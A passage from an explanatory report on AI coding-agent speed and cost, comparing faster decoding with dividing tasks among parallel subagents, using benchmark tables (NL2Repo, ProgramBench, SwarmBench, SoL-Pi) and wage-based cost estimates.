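That estimate holds only if every part of the wait becomes 14 times shorter. In the logs of daily use, a typical Codex step took 3.1 seconds to produce the first token and 3 seconds to generate the rest. At 750 tokens per second, generating the rest would take a quarter of a second. Unless the service also shortened the wait for the first token, the whole model call would still take about 3.3 seconds, making it only 1.8 times as fast as before.

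Tools also limit the gain. If they take 35% of the time, as in the TomasuLLM runs on SWE-bench Verified, making all model calls 14 times faster speeds up the whole attempt by a factor of 2.5. Tools would then take 88% of the remaining time, and very little of that could be saved by running them during model calls.

How much extra a user should pay for faster decoding depends on how much money they lose by waiting. The 20-step task used to illustrate caching cost $0.54 with a prefix cache and took 200 seconds to decode. Decoding 14 times faster would save 186 seconds, worth $1.73 at the full wage of $33.54 an hour, so a faster tier would be worthwhile at up to about 4.2 times the normal price. If the user loses only a quarter of the waiting time, the break-even price is about 1.8 times the normal one.

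Whether faster service lowers quality depends on how the provider achieves the speed. Faster chips, smaller batches and speculative decoding leave the model essentially unchanged, but storing the weights in fewer bits changes it. In the energy experiments by Abkin and colleagues, agents with 4-bit weights wrote more and solved fewer tasks.

### Dividing a task among subagents

The largest reported time savings from dividing a task come from search. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes a main agent that directs up to 300 subagents. On large searches, the system cuts the number of sequential steps by a factor of 3 to 4.5 compared with a single agent, and the running time by a factor of up to 4.5. Subagents can also improve quality. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* cites Moonshot's technical report on an earlier version, Kimi K2.5, which scored 78.4 on BrowseComp with subagents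 and 60.6 without. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, these tasks use significantly more credits than standard ones.

Collecting 200 articles is easy to divide among subagents, because each article is a separate job and the results only need to go into one list. Code is harder to divide. Fixing the username bug takes two nearly identical changes in one file, so two subagents would both have to read the file. The main agent would also spend longer giving instructions than making the second change itself.

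OpenAI offers a similar option for coding, Ultra mode. Vaughan (2026) explains in *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* that the Max setting lets one agent work longer, while Ultra splits the task among several agents and bills each at the full rate. AlgeriaTech reports that Ultra runs four agents by default and is meant to finish demanding tasks sooner. Tests of ordinary subagents in Codex, which can use the same model, give a better idea of how splitting a task affects the code.

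#### Measured times on whole programs

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, November 2026) compared Codex with and without subagents on tasks large enough to divide. In NL2Repo, the agent writes a Python library from a written specification. In ProgramBench, it recreates an existing program that it can run but whose code it can't see. The main agent decided how to divide the work and typically started 7 to 10 subagents. The score is the percentage of hidden tests passed, averaged over 30 randomly chosen tasks.

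| Benchmark and model | Score, alone | Score, subagents | Minutes, alone | Minutes, subagents | Cost, alone | Cost, subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 | 70.6 | 26.6 | 19.3 | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 | 77.4 | 39.3 | 40.2 | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 | 71.0 | 18.0 | 24.0 | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 | 84.2 | 60.8 | 52.4 | $5.50 | $14.30 |

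(All costs use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they compare token use across the models.)

Subagents saved time in two of the four comparisons and lost time in the other two. The best result was a 27% shorter run on NL2Repo, which saved 7.3 minutes. That time is worth about $4 at the full wage, but the subagents cost an extra $8.54. Score gains were also small. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, and more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from one task.

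The type of test affected how soon working in parallel improved the score. NL2Repo tests parts of the library separately, and after five minutes the agents with subagents passed 47.2% of its tests, compared with 16.9% for the single agent. ProgramBench tests the whole program, so nothing passes until an agent has connected the parts. With subagents, the main agent wrote the connecting file after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 minutes for an agent working alone.

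When the subagents used a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the average score fell below the single agent's on both benchmarks, and the cost was still higher. The ProgramBench run got shorter, at 28.3 minutes.

Subagents helped more on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, where they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points. Some of that gain probably came from extra checking rather than from working in parallel, because a single agent scored 6.7 points higher when instructed to examine the original program thoroughly before writing code. The instruction raised the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for subagents. The median gains were further apart than the averages, at 1.3 points from the instruction and 4.9 from subagents. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks its work for longer without a reminder, subagents added only 2.8 points.

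#### Repeated reading

Dividing a task can in principle save tokens, because each agent has a shorter history to reread. By the earlier formula, one agent needs about h × K² / 2 input tokens for K steps that add h tokens each, while m subagents taking K/m steps each together need about h × K² / (2m). The higher costs in the Codex experiments therefore suggest that the subagents together did much more work than a single agent. Each subagent has to read the instructions and learn how its part fits the rest, and it also runs its own checks.

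*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) found that agents that operate graphical interfaces can use either more or fewer tokens and steps when several work in parallel. On web searches that took one agent only a few steps, a system with several workers needed about 22% more steps and 4.35 times as many tokens, because it repeated the full instructions to each worker in every round. On online shopping tasks, it used about a quarter of the tokens and a third of the steps that a different single agent used.

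#### Conflicts between the parts

Codex subagents all work on the same files, so one can overwrite another's changes. Giving each subagent its own copy prevents this, but someone then has to merge the copies. In a set of longer runs, Lyu and colleagues instead told the main agent never to let two subagents write to the same file.

That rule doesn't prevent mistakes in how the parts fit together. When agents built an interpreter for Lua, the main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. The result failed 76 tests that a single agent's version passed. Of these, 69 depended on a connection between the core and two of the libraries, and no agent had been responsible for that connection.

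The main agent can also damage finished parts. While building a compiler, one main agent added a check that rejected text followed by a line break, which made every import line invalid. None of the 27 tests it then ran revealed the fault, because they all used one-line programs. Two of 30 long runs with subagents ended with a program that could not be built, compared with none of 38 runs by single agents.

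Dividing the work among agents can still help on a very long task. When the task was to write a program that displays differences between files, agents with subagents scored 16.2 points higher after 8.5 hours than a single agent did after 20 hours. They cost $1,201, compared with $260 for the single agent. Each figure comes from one run. The single agent put almost all its code in one file, while the subagents wrote 22 files, which Lyu and colleagues think may explain part of the difference in scores.

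#### Coordination

Running more agents at once doesn't necessarily save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) measures the average number of subagents running at once and the speedup, which is the time their work would take in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but its speedup was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper recommends reducing unnecessary waiting and repeated work.

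Even a high ratio doesn't show that subagents are faster than a single agent. Suppose planning takes 2 minutes, five subagents work for 4 minutes each at the same time, and combining their results takes 3 minutes. The work would take 25 minutes in sequence and takes 9 in parallel, so the ratio is 2.8. But if one agent could do the whole job in 10 minutes, the subagents save the user only one minute.

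*SoL-Pi* (2026) compares a single agent with two groups of 20 workers, each group with a coordinator, giving each setup two hours to speed up a small program. The score is the number of simulated machine cycles the program needs, so lower is better. The single agent reached 1,333 cycles for $39.20. The first group reached 1,366 cycles for $82.12, and the second, whose workers had a more efficient harness, reached 1,127 cycles for $60.11. The workers used the cheaper Luna model, while the single agent and the coordinators used Sol. Each result comes from one run, but both groups used the same models, so the harness is a likely reason only one group beat the single agent.
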